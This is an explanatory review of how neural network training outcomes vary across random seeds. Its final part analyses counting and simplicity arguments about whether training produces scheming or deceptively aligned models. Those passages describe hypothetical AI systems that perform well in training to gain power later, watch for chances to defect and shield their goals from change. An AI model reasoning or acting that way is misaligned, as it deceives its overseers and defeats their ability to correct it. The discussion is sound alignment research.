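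where $\varepsilon_i$ is the fraction of runs that misclassify image $i$. Jordan proves that the excess of the observed variance over this amount, multiplied by $m/(m-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the true error rate, which is the error rate on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimated standard deviation of the true error rate was 0.52 points after 4 epochs and only 0.033 points after 64.

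Jordan attributes the variation in test accuracy among equally good networks to the networks being calibrated as a group. This means that if a fraction $q$ of runs label certain images "cat", then about a fraction $q$ of those images show cats. In a task with two classes, among the images that a fraction $q$ of runs assign to class 1, a fraction $q$ belong to class 1, and runs mislabel those with probability $1-q$. Runs mislabel the others with probability $q$. The average error rate on these images is therefore $2q(1-q)$, while the variance of the error on any single image is $q(1-q)$, half as much. If errors on different images are independent, test error has variance $\mathrm{err}/(2m)$, where $\mathrm{err}$ is the average error rate and $m$ is the number of test images. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Across 511 two-class versions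 of CIFAR-10, this formula predicted the standard deviation of test error with an $R^2$ of 0.996.

Two runs disagree about one of these images with probability $2q(1-q)$, so they disagree roughly as often as each is wrong. At an accuracy of 94.42%, they would disagree on over 500 of the 10,000 test images. Runs can therefore have nearly equal accuracy even when the distribution over functions is broad.

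Even accuracy varies more when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Differences between seeds in other properties can also persist across test sets. *Certified* robustness is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change to the input alters the label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports correlations of at least 96.6% between seeds' scores on two test sets for handwritten digits, so seeds that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

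### Language models that agree on familiar inputs

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a narrower task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times from the same pretrained copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the random choice of batches.

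All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The training data was evidently consistent with two strategies, one that uses grammar and one that mostly compares words, and scores on ordinary test examples did not reveal which one a model had learned.

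How much accuracy varies between runs can also depend on the size of the model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

Fewer studies repeat pretraining. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds to produce the MultiBERTs. The pretraining seed still affected the results after fine-tuning, though the study did not isolate the cause. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the initial weights and which examples were in each batch.

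Most of these fifty runs were alike. Accuracy on standard question sets varied little between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and the models learned linguistic features at about the same training steps. Individual answers varied more. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If four answer options were equally common, two models with a kappa of 0.5 would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

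Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy fell suddenly. With only ten models, the true rate of such failures at this size could be anywhere from a few percent to over half.

### Runs that split into groups

A mean and a standard deviation describe $\mu_T$ poorly if runs form separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds at each model size. The training sums had at most 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, some runs added the longer numbers well while others mostly failed, with few in between.

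Scoring answers only as right or wrong could create such a gap artificially. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure (the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, averaged over examples) and still found the two groups.

Larger models succeeded more often, but an apparently sudden improvement with size may reflect only a small rise in the probability of success. For example, if 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the most common result switches from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size may see a jump, a gradual trend or a decline, depending on the seeds. Some thresholds are real, however, since models with a single layer never handled the longer sums, whatever their width.

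Zhao and colleagues also looked for groups among training runs of a larger language model, Qwen2.5. Pretraining it repeatedly was impractical, so they replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-weight version split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With 5% questions, most runs failed to learn the format, and with more than 20%, all 80 learned it. The experiment randomized only two layers of a pretrained network, so the proportions may be quite different under full pretraining.

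Random timing could produce such groups. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that, in the ten Pythia seeds, certain abilities appear abruptly when a model learns the attention patterns they need, and that the timing varies by seed. A run without the ability may therefore just need more training. If the ability has the same small chance of appearing at every step, and the average wait equals the length of training, 63% of runs will have it at the end. If training lasts twice as long, 86% will.

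Other recent studies report complete failures on some seeds. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), which trained about 400 image generators, three of ten runs of the smallest model diverged. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) trained small language models to imitate larger ones. Under some methods, between a third and two fifths of seeds collapsed, but the study used too few seeds to measure those rates well. A study with so few runs can also miss the split between successful and failed runs. If success and failure are equally likely, three runs will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time, which makes the spread look deceptively small.

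### Equal loss and different later learning

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the largest of the recent pretraining studies. Yang and Park pretrained a six-layer transformer 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so the model had to infer their positions. They then fine-tuned every model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, while the test examples combined cities from both groups.

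The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most runs did badly, with 216 of the 278 scoring below 0.205 and only three reaching 0.40. At that rate, a study of 100 runs would have had about a one in three chance of producing no run that reached 0.40. Loss was little help in finding the good models. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, two scored above 0.30, about as many as would be expected among 27 runs chosen at random.

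Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. When they trained a poor model to match the hidden activations of a good one, and continued this during fine-tuning, its score on the mixed test rose to 0.28. A second poor model's score rose to 0.27. Training a poor model to match the good model's outputs instead left the score at 0.07, although it brought the two models' predictions closer together. The distribution over functions, measured on pretraining text, therefore omits something that affects what the networks learn later.

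The method also worked on Pythia models with 160 million weights. Copying activations from a strong seed's model into a weak seed's model raised accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of two-step question from 0.256 to 0.403, compared with a control in which the weak model imitated itself. Copying worked only with the deeper layers.

### Initial weights and data order

Jordan reviews several studies with conflicting results on whether the initial weights or the data order causes more variation between runs. Fort and colleagues found that, at a low learning rate, data order affected predictions less than the initial weights did. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that fixing the initial weights made runs more consistent, while fixing the data order had no effect. Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order mattered more than the initial weights.

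*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* suggests that there may be no general answer to how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between runs. Changing a single bit of the initial weights produced as much disagreement between runs as changing every random choice. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on the length of training. If any small difference is enough to produce the full spread, the contributions of the separate sources do not add up to the total.

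To see how this can happen, let one coin flip stand for the initial weights and another for the data order, and suppose a run succeeds if the coins match. Half of all runs succeed, and fixing either coin alone leaves that rate unchanged. Neither coin has any effect on average, but together they determine the result, which statisticians call an interaction.

Yang and Park found something similar when they combined the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights performed with other data orders, or how well its data order performed with other initial weights. In their setting, then, it makes little sense to look for a good initialization without considering the data order.

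### Copies that separate early in training

A training run can also be copied partway through to find out when its outcome becomes fixed. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced this test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with different data orders and augmentation. Then they measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two final weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$. In terms of the loss, the height of the barrier is

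$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta')-\alpha L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big].$$

If there is almost no barrier, the two networks are linearly connected. The main result, summarized in *Model Merging* (2026), is that copies of standard image classifiers end up linearly connected if they split after an early phase of training. From then on, the remaining randomness affects only which network training reaches within one linearly connected region.

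In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the ongoing randomness of training by giving two copies of a 20-layer residual network the same CIFAR-10 batches with the same augmentation. They first changed one copy slightly, so any later separation between the copies must come from that change.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial size at the start of training produced a large barrier, and that changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes, at 10% of the initial scale, produced any barrier. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the start. Combining these settings did not eliminate the early barriers.

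One possible reason for this sensitivity, based on the training Jacobian of a small network, is that training amplifies small changes in some directions, and almost any random change has a component along those directions. The analogy with chaotic systems is loose, because small differences in those systems grow exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between copies nor the barrier did.

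Two networks that compute the same function can still have a loss barrier on the straight line between them. In the product model with target 1, the weights $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,2)$ both give exactly 1, and a curve of perfect solutions joins them. But the midpoint of the straight line is $(1.25,\,1.25)$, where the product is 1.56 and the loss is 0.16. Permutation symmetry can create barriers in the same way, since two networks may have the same hidden units in a different order.

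Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers, although the same kind of matching usually lowers them at least somewhat for networks with separate random starts. The matching algorithm is approximate and does not account for rescaling, so some barriers might still separate equivalent networks. But copies with larger barriers between them also had less similar hidden activations, which suggests real differences in function.

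The 100 fine-tuned BERT models are stronger evidence that barriers can reflect behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped those models by how they were connected in weight space. The groups were essentially the same as those from the grammar test, with the more successful models in one region and the models that relied on word overlap in another.

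All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining does not always determine which region the final weights reach. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained models are generally much more stable than randomly initialized ones, but that more pretraining can make them less stable. They fine-tuned MultiBERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five language tasks, the 2-million-step checkpoint produced the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, was also less stable after longer pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect overfitting to the pretraining data but did not establish the cause.

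These results limit the usefulness of saving computation by copying a partly trained network and finishing the training many times. This method gives samples from the final distribution *conditional* on the shared early phase. If that phase has already determined the region of weight space where training ends, the copies will understate the spread of $\mu_T$, however many there are.

### Similar paths in prediction space

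Runs whose weights move apart can still make very similar predictions throughout training. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, optimizer, regularization, augmentation and seed. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 models. They represented each model by its predicted probabilities for all 50,000 training images, as a point in a 450,000-dimensional space.

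Mao and colleagues mapped the distances between models. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of a measure of how well the map preserves those distances, and 50 dimensions accounted for 98%. To compare networks that learn at different speeds, the team matched them by progress towards the correct labels. Networks that differed only in their initial weights followed nearly the same path. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimization method.

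Some of this similarity is unavoidable. Untrained networks give every class about the same probability, and successful training ends near the correct labels, so all the paths start and end in similar places. But they also follow a common route between these two points, and that route is far from the shortest one. Networks that first learned random labels started from a very different place and soon joined the common route. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models to argue that the paths occupy few dimensions because of the task, not because the networks lack flexibility.

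On test images, three dimensions accounted for 63% of the measure, and networks with the same architecture tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. This agrees with Jordan's finding of independent errors, because each image has its own error rate, which is the same across runs. Runs therefore mostly fail on the same difficult images, but which of those images a particular run gets wrong is close to random.

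The distances in this study are averages over thousands of images, so disagreement on a few images barely changes them. The images also come from the same source as the training data. Similar average paths are therefore compatible with the differences that McCoy and colleagues found on sentences with exchanged subjects and objects. They still suggest that $\mu_T$ is much narrower over predictions on ordinary inputs than over weights.

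### How removing training data shifts the distribution

The direct way to measure how a training example affected a model is to remove it and train again, but the new run also differs from the old one by chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare distributions. They define the influence of example $k$ as a difference between $\mu_D$, the distribution of final weights from training on dataset $D$, and $\mu_{D\setminus k}$, the distribution from training without $k$. They also allow the comparison to be between the distributions of some network output under the two. The difference may be a change in the mean, a change in the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

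Detecting the effect of one training example by retraining takes many runs. If removing the example shifts the mean output by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, a study needs about 1,600 runs with it and 1,600 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. Researchers had earlier concluded that methods for predicting the effect of removing single examples do not work. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that these methods can accurately predict the effect on the distribution across runs even when they predict individual retrained networks poorly.

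One such method differentiates through a training run. Give example $k$ the weight $1-\epsilon$ in the loss, so that $\epsilon=1$ removes it, and let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights $\theta_t$ with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. Differentiating the SGD step gives

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\mathbb 1[k\in I_t]\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $I_t$ and the indicator is 1 if the batch contains example $k$. Each batch with the example adds a push away from what that example teaches. The curvature of the loss then shrinks or amplifies the accumulated effect, as in the training Jacobian. Adding the final $r$ to the weights of each run gives approximate samples from $\mu_{D\setminus k}$ without retraining. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, removing a group of examples and actually retraining gave a distribution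 closer to these predictions than to the original distribution.

A run with $N$ training examples contains example $k$ in a fraction $b/N$ of its batches on average. Once the weights have settled at a minimum with Hessian $H$, the shrinking and the pushes balance when $Hr=\nabla\ell_k/N$, so

$$r=\frac1N\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k(\theta).$$

Apart from the factor $1/N$, this is the influence function, a classical formula from statistics. For example, fitting a single number $\theta$ to ten values by least squares gives their mean. If the mean is 5 and we remove the value 14, the formula predicts a shift of $(5-14)/10=-0.9$, to 4.1. The exact new mean is 4.

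The usual derivation of influence functions assumes a loss with a unique minimum, which neural networks lack. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the derivative along a run converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions of the loss. Their theorem requires that the learning rate decrease suitably, that the run converge to a local minimum, and that the loss near that minimum meet several conditions. If the run converged to a saddle, the derivative would diverge. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions had almost no effect on the outputs.

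The result still concerns small shifts around each run's endpoint. Suppose removing an example moves the ridge in the two-valley loss from 0.8 to 0.7. The probability of ending in valley A falls from 0.8 to 0.7, because runs that start between the two positions now end in the other valley. An influence function estimates a short shift within each run's own valley, so it predicts no change in that probability. A second theorem, for Boltzmann distributions at low temperature, assumes that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes cases where removing it would make one minimum better than another. Influence functions may therefore predict changes in local spread well but miss changes in which kind of solution training finds.

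### Models too expensive to train repeatedly

Frontier models, the largest and most capable of their day, cost too much to pretrain many times. Van der Wal and colleagues went no larger than 410 million weights because they had limited computing resources. The largest repeated pretraining they mention is by Madaan and colleagues, who trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. For each number of runs, the table gives the 95% upper limit on the probability of an outcome that never appears in those runs.

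| Training | Runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, each training length | 60,000 | 0.005% |
| Six-layer transformer on city data | 278 | 1.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuning only | 100 | 3% |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 11% |
| Pythia, each size | 10 | 26% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 10 | 26% |
| A model trained once | 1 | 95% |

Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute than repeating the whole training run, but it samples a different distribution because the pretraining seed stays fixed. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models 14 times each. For most of these models, scores varied much less between fine-tuning runs than between pretraining seeds, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed most of the variation.

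Frequencies measured on a smaller model can also be wrong for a larger one. Under the data mixture that split the smaller Qwen2.5 model's runs into two groups, the version with 1.5 billion weights learned the answer format in every run. Someone who had trained only the smaller model would have expected the larger one to have a substantial failure rate.

Van der Wal and colleagues had some success in applying what they learned from small models to larger ones. They fitted a statistical model to the changes in the weights of Pythia models during training. Using the fits to models with 31 to 160 million weights, they identified the two outliers among the ten largest models. But the method required the larger model's own training history, and its predictions became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

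## Counting arguments about which goals training would produce

Some AI safety researchers argue that training could produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour in training serves some other goal. One of their main arguments is that many goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, and few of them are what the developers intended, so an unintended goal is likely. Whether this follows depends on which probability distribution "likely" refers to. A uniform distribution over functions makes badly wrong predictions about ordinary networks. Nobody has calculated the probabilities under the posterior or $\mu_T$ for models capable of having such goals.

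### The argument step by step

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) calls a model deceptively aligned if it does what its developers want during training because it is trying to look aligned for some further purpose. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the narrower term "schemer" for a model that seeks high reward in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Reward is the feedback signal that training uses to compute gradients, and an episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. To scheme, a model also needs situational awareness, an understanding of the process that is training it.

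Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within each episode. A model that values exactly this will get high reward. So will a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, if it works out that good performance now will put it in a position to make paperclips later. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument as follows:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It must value the rewarded outcome, something that closely tracks that outcome, or reward itself.
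2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well in training.
4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The second premise holds only if scheming is a good strategy. Carlsmith doubts that it always is, since training may keep changing a model's goals even while the model performs well, and the goals that survive may never gain much power. The conclusion is also narrower than the claim that training produces the wrong goal, because a model can have an unintended goal without scheming.

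The step from 3 to 4 turns a count of goals into a claim about $\mu_T$. It is valid if SGD is equally likely to produce any individual model that gets high reward. Carlsmith calls the argument with this assumption the strict counting argument. He does not rely on it, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect which models SGD finds. In his analogy, a neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 91% if he was equally likely to choose any restaurant, and 50% if he was equally likely to choose either cuisine. Both figures are wrong if Bob prefers Mexican food.

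Selection during training may outweigh even an enormous ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel that ratio, and large training runs take far more steps. The numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if the selection favours non-schemers. In the terms of the volume hypothesis, a large density ratio can outweigh a large volume ratio.

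Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. This version expresses uncertainty about $\mu_T$ itself and assigns no distribution to individual models. Carlsmith calls it unprincipled and informal. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25% that scheming would be a substantial part of why a model performs well in training. This estimate is for a coherently goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat better than human level, that developers have trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

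### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. More functions memorize the training data than generalize from it, because a function that generalizes has to give particular answers on new inputs, while one that only memorizes can give any answer. By the counting argument, SGD should therefore find a function that memorizes.

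Treating all functions that fit the training data as equally likely gives the wrong prediction for a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ functions from pairs to sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of the functions answer all of them correctly. Under a uniform distribution over those functions, every unseen answer is a random guess, so the expected accuracy on new problems is about 0.005%. Real networks trained on this task generalized to the test problems.

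The count includes functions that no small network could compute, since writing down a typical one takes about 179 megabytes. But networks can represent many bad solutions. Belrose and Pope point to poisoned networks, whose training rewarded poor performance on held-out data. In one two-class task, these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, compared with 98.5% for networks trained with ordinary SGD. So ordinary training avoids bad solutions that the same network could have reached under a different loss.

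Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to sample the chord. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

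Belrose and Pope discuss a repair proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, which is to apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. They suspect that people who worry about scheming picture a model as a general-purpose planner with a separate slot for its goal. If that were right, the goal would explain the behaviour, and one could be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over behaviours. They reject this picture and treat goals as a way of summarizing patterns of behaviour.

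For a training run, however, Huemer's rule selects variables more basic than either, namely the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the remaining random choices $\omega$, which explain everything else. The recipe specifies how to draw both, so we don't need indifference. Pushing their distribution through training gives $\mu_T$, but the result is difficult to calculate.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Their objection to the counting argument does not establish a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but does not show what training does.

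### Counting programs or weights instead of functions

In the discussion that followed the essay, Hubinger and others replied that the overfitting argument fails because it counts each function once, when it should count every way of implementing it. Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long. A program that adds might need 100 particular bits and leave 900 that do nothing, so there are $2^{900}$ such programs. A program that stores the training sums in a table might need 600 bits, which leaves 400 for its answers on other problems. The second group computes far more functions but contains at most $2^{400}$ programs. A uniform distribution over programs therefore favours addition by a factor of at least $2^{500}$, much as random networks favour simple functions.

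This reply accounts for generalization, but it also changes the argument for scheming. In comments written after September 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A program that specifies helpfulness as its goal needs bits to describe helpfulness, whereas random bits can fill in the goal of a program that leaves it open, and nearly all the resulting goals are unintended. Counting the goals and measuring the length of the fixed part of the program give the same total probability.

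Another commenter had objected that real training goes better than such counts suggest, citing an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a model learned to play a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the level, and the model learned to move right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the mixed episodes. The result is evidence against uniform distributions over functions. Byrnes replied that almost any goal is compatible with good training performance only if the model can scheme, and that scheming was far beyond the model in the experiment. The argument has to assume this ability, so it provides little evidence about weaker systems.

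Hubinger already compared models by length in 2022. He assumes a posterior whose prior halves the probability of a program with each additional bit. He divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure, and a goal, and assumes that every model that performs well on a demanding task needs roughly the same first two parts, so the comparison depends on the goal. An aligned model has to contain either a full description of the developers' intended goal or a reliable pointer to it, and both get longer as that goal becomes more complex. A deceptive model can have the simplest long-term goal available, whose length stays the same. Hubinger concludes that, as the intended goal becomes more complex, deceptive models should eventually be simpler than aligned ones.

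The saving from a simpler goal may be small. Carlsmith notes that schemers and non-schemers alike need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer saves only on the part that connects one of these concepts to the model's motivation. Scheming also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and keep checking for a chance to defect. Hubinger agrees that deceptive models do worse on speed, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

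Which model is more probable depends on how much extra running time lowers a model's probability compared with extra length. Suppose a deceptive model's goal is 10 bits shorter but the model runs 10% slower. If doubling the running time lowers the probability as much as adding one bit of code, the slowdown is equivalent to about 0.14 extra bits, and the deceptive model is favoured by a factor of about 900. If doubling it is equivalent to adding 100 bits, the slowdown is equivalent to 13.75 extra bits, and the other model is favoured by a factor of about 13. Neither rate comes from measurements of real training.

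Belrose and Pope doubt that reasoning about programs applies to neural networks at all. They add that the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This tendency can't rule out scheming, since a language model already gives completely different answers when one word of an instruction changes.

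For the Bayesian posterior $\pi$, a counting argument should use the total probability that $\mu_0$ gives to weight settings that fit the training data and implement an unintended goal. Simplicity of code is only a rough guide to this probability. Existing methods estimate the volume around one trained network, but the argument requires totals for two classes, networks with the intended goal and networks with an unintended one, and a test of which class a network belongs to.

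### One model, several answers

A toy model shows how much the choice of distribution can change the conclusion. Its weights are ten bits, each set by a fair coin flip, so all 1,024 settings are equally likely. The first three bits determine what kind of model it is.

- If they are 000, the model pursues the intended goal and the other seven bits do nothing.
- If they are 001, the model behaves well in training for the sake of another goal. The next four bits pick one of 16 such goals, and the last three do nothing.
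- With any of the other six beginnings, the model fails the training task.

Each beginning covers 128 settings. The 17 goals that fit the training data lead to 17 different functions, because models with different goals behave differently outside training. Under a uniform distribution over those functions, the probability of an unintended goal is 16/17, or 94%. Guess and check accepts 128 settings with the intended goal and 128 with an unintended one, so the probability is 50%. With 32 unintended goals instead of 16, the uniform distribution would give 97%, but guess and check would still give 50%, because each unintended goal would have half as many settings.

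To illustrate Hubinger's point about complex objectives, suppose the intended goal is more complicated, so that the model pursues it only if the next four bits also have particular values. Only 8 settings then implement it, and guess and check gives an unintended goal with probability 128/136, which is 94% again.

Training also moves the settings that fail at first, which neither count includes. In the example with the simpler intended goal, if training moves settings with five of the six failing beginnings to the intended goal and settings with the sixth to another goal, an unintended goal has probability 256/1,024, or 25%. If it instead moves settings with only one of the six to the intended goal and the rest to another goal, that probability is 75%.

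| Distribution | Probability of an unintended goal |
|---|---|
| Uniform over functions that fit | 94% |
| Posterior, simple intended goal | 50% |
| Posterior, intended goal that needs four more bits | 94% |
| Training-induced, five failing beginnings lead to the intended goal | 25% |
| Training-induced, one failing beginning leads to the intended goal | 75% |

The dispute continued in similar terms in 2026. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that if one counted the weight settings of an immense transformer, some fraction would be superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly to humans. The post's author replied that few of the DNA sequences that could code for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to creationist arguments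 that evolution could not have found working biological structures because they are so rare.

These comparisons refute a count that ignores selection. They are less effective against Carlsmith's version, which includes only models that already get high reward. Evolution could favour legs because legs helped animals survive, but reward cannot favour one goal over another if both lead to the same behaviour. Something else about training would have to favour the intended goal. The 2026 post accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but says we should give them less weight the further they are from how training works.

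### High and low path dependence

Inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to produce one solution than another that fits the data equally well. Hubinger considers two accounts of it. Under high path dependence, runs can end at very different models depending on the route they take through weight space. Under low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on. He treats these as the ends of a spectrum, and in 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

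The distinction concerns how much of $\mu_T$ the course of training determines. Let $A$ be the event that a run ends with an unintended goal, and let $c$ be the state of the run at an early checkpoint. Then

$$\mu_T(A)=\mathbb E_c\big[\Pr(A\mid c)\big].$$

$\Pr(A\mid c)$ is close to 0 for some checkpoints and close to 1 for others if the path matters, and about the same for every checkpoint if it doesn't. In Hubinger's low path-dependence case, the runs also have the same outcome, so this common value is near 0 or 1.

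Whether runs agree is a separate question from whether the result depends on the path. Guess and check has no path, but its draws can still differ, as they do in the ten-bit example. As evidence of high path dependence, Hubinger cites the BERT models that scored alike on ordinary examples but very differently on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. He also cites reinforcement learning, where runs with the same set-up sometimes master a task and sometimes learn almost nothing. But a broad posterior could produce such differences without any effect of the path. As evidence of low path dependence, he cites grokking and the correlation that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and the posterior. That correlation suggests that the path adds little for common functions on simple tasks, but it doesn't show that runs converge on one solution.

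Copying a run partway through training and finishing each copy separately tests more directly whether the path training takes affects the final goal. If copies made at step 1,000 all end with the same goal, while separate runs end with different ones, something in the first 1,000 steps determined the goal. Experiments of this kind on image classifiers found that an early phase often determines which linearly connected region the weights end in, but they did not measure goals.

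Under low path dependence, Hubinger relies on the comparison of simplicity and speed. Under high path dependence, he argues from the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, aims that correlate with the intended goal, such as moving right in the coin game. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. By then, its understanding of what the developers want is more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent could correct the proxies or replace them with a pointer to the developers' wishes, but Hubinger expects either to take many small steps. It could also extend the proxies into long-term goals, which he thinks is a quick change with a large benefit, because a model with almost any long-term goal then has a reason to use everything it knows about the training objective.

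After that change, reward no longer depends on the goal's content, so gradient descent is unlikely to alter it. If this is right, the final goals would follow the distribution of early proxies rather than a uniform distribution over all possible goals. Goals related to the training tasks would be much more common than the goal of making paperclips.

Carlsmith questions several steps of this account. It is unclear whether SGD can turn a non-schemer into a schemer through a series of small changes that each improve reward. Before a model has situational awareness, training penalizes long-term goals whenever they reduce reward within the episode. Once a schemer's goal no longer affects its performance, other pressures in training might keep changing the goal, which would make scheming less useful for protecting it.

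### What evidence could distinguish the two sides

Behaviour in training can't settle the dispute, because the models in question behave identically there. Let $D$ be the record of a model's behaviour once it is capable of scheming. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{schemer}\mid D)}{\Pr(\text{aligned}\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{schemer})}{\Pr(\text{aligned})}\cdot\frac{\Pr(D\mid\text{schemer})}{\Pr(D\mid\text{aligned})}.$$

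If both kinds of model would certainly have produced $D$, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. A thousand runs with perfect training scores would not change them. The two sides disagree about the prior odds.

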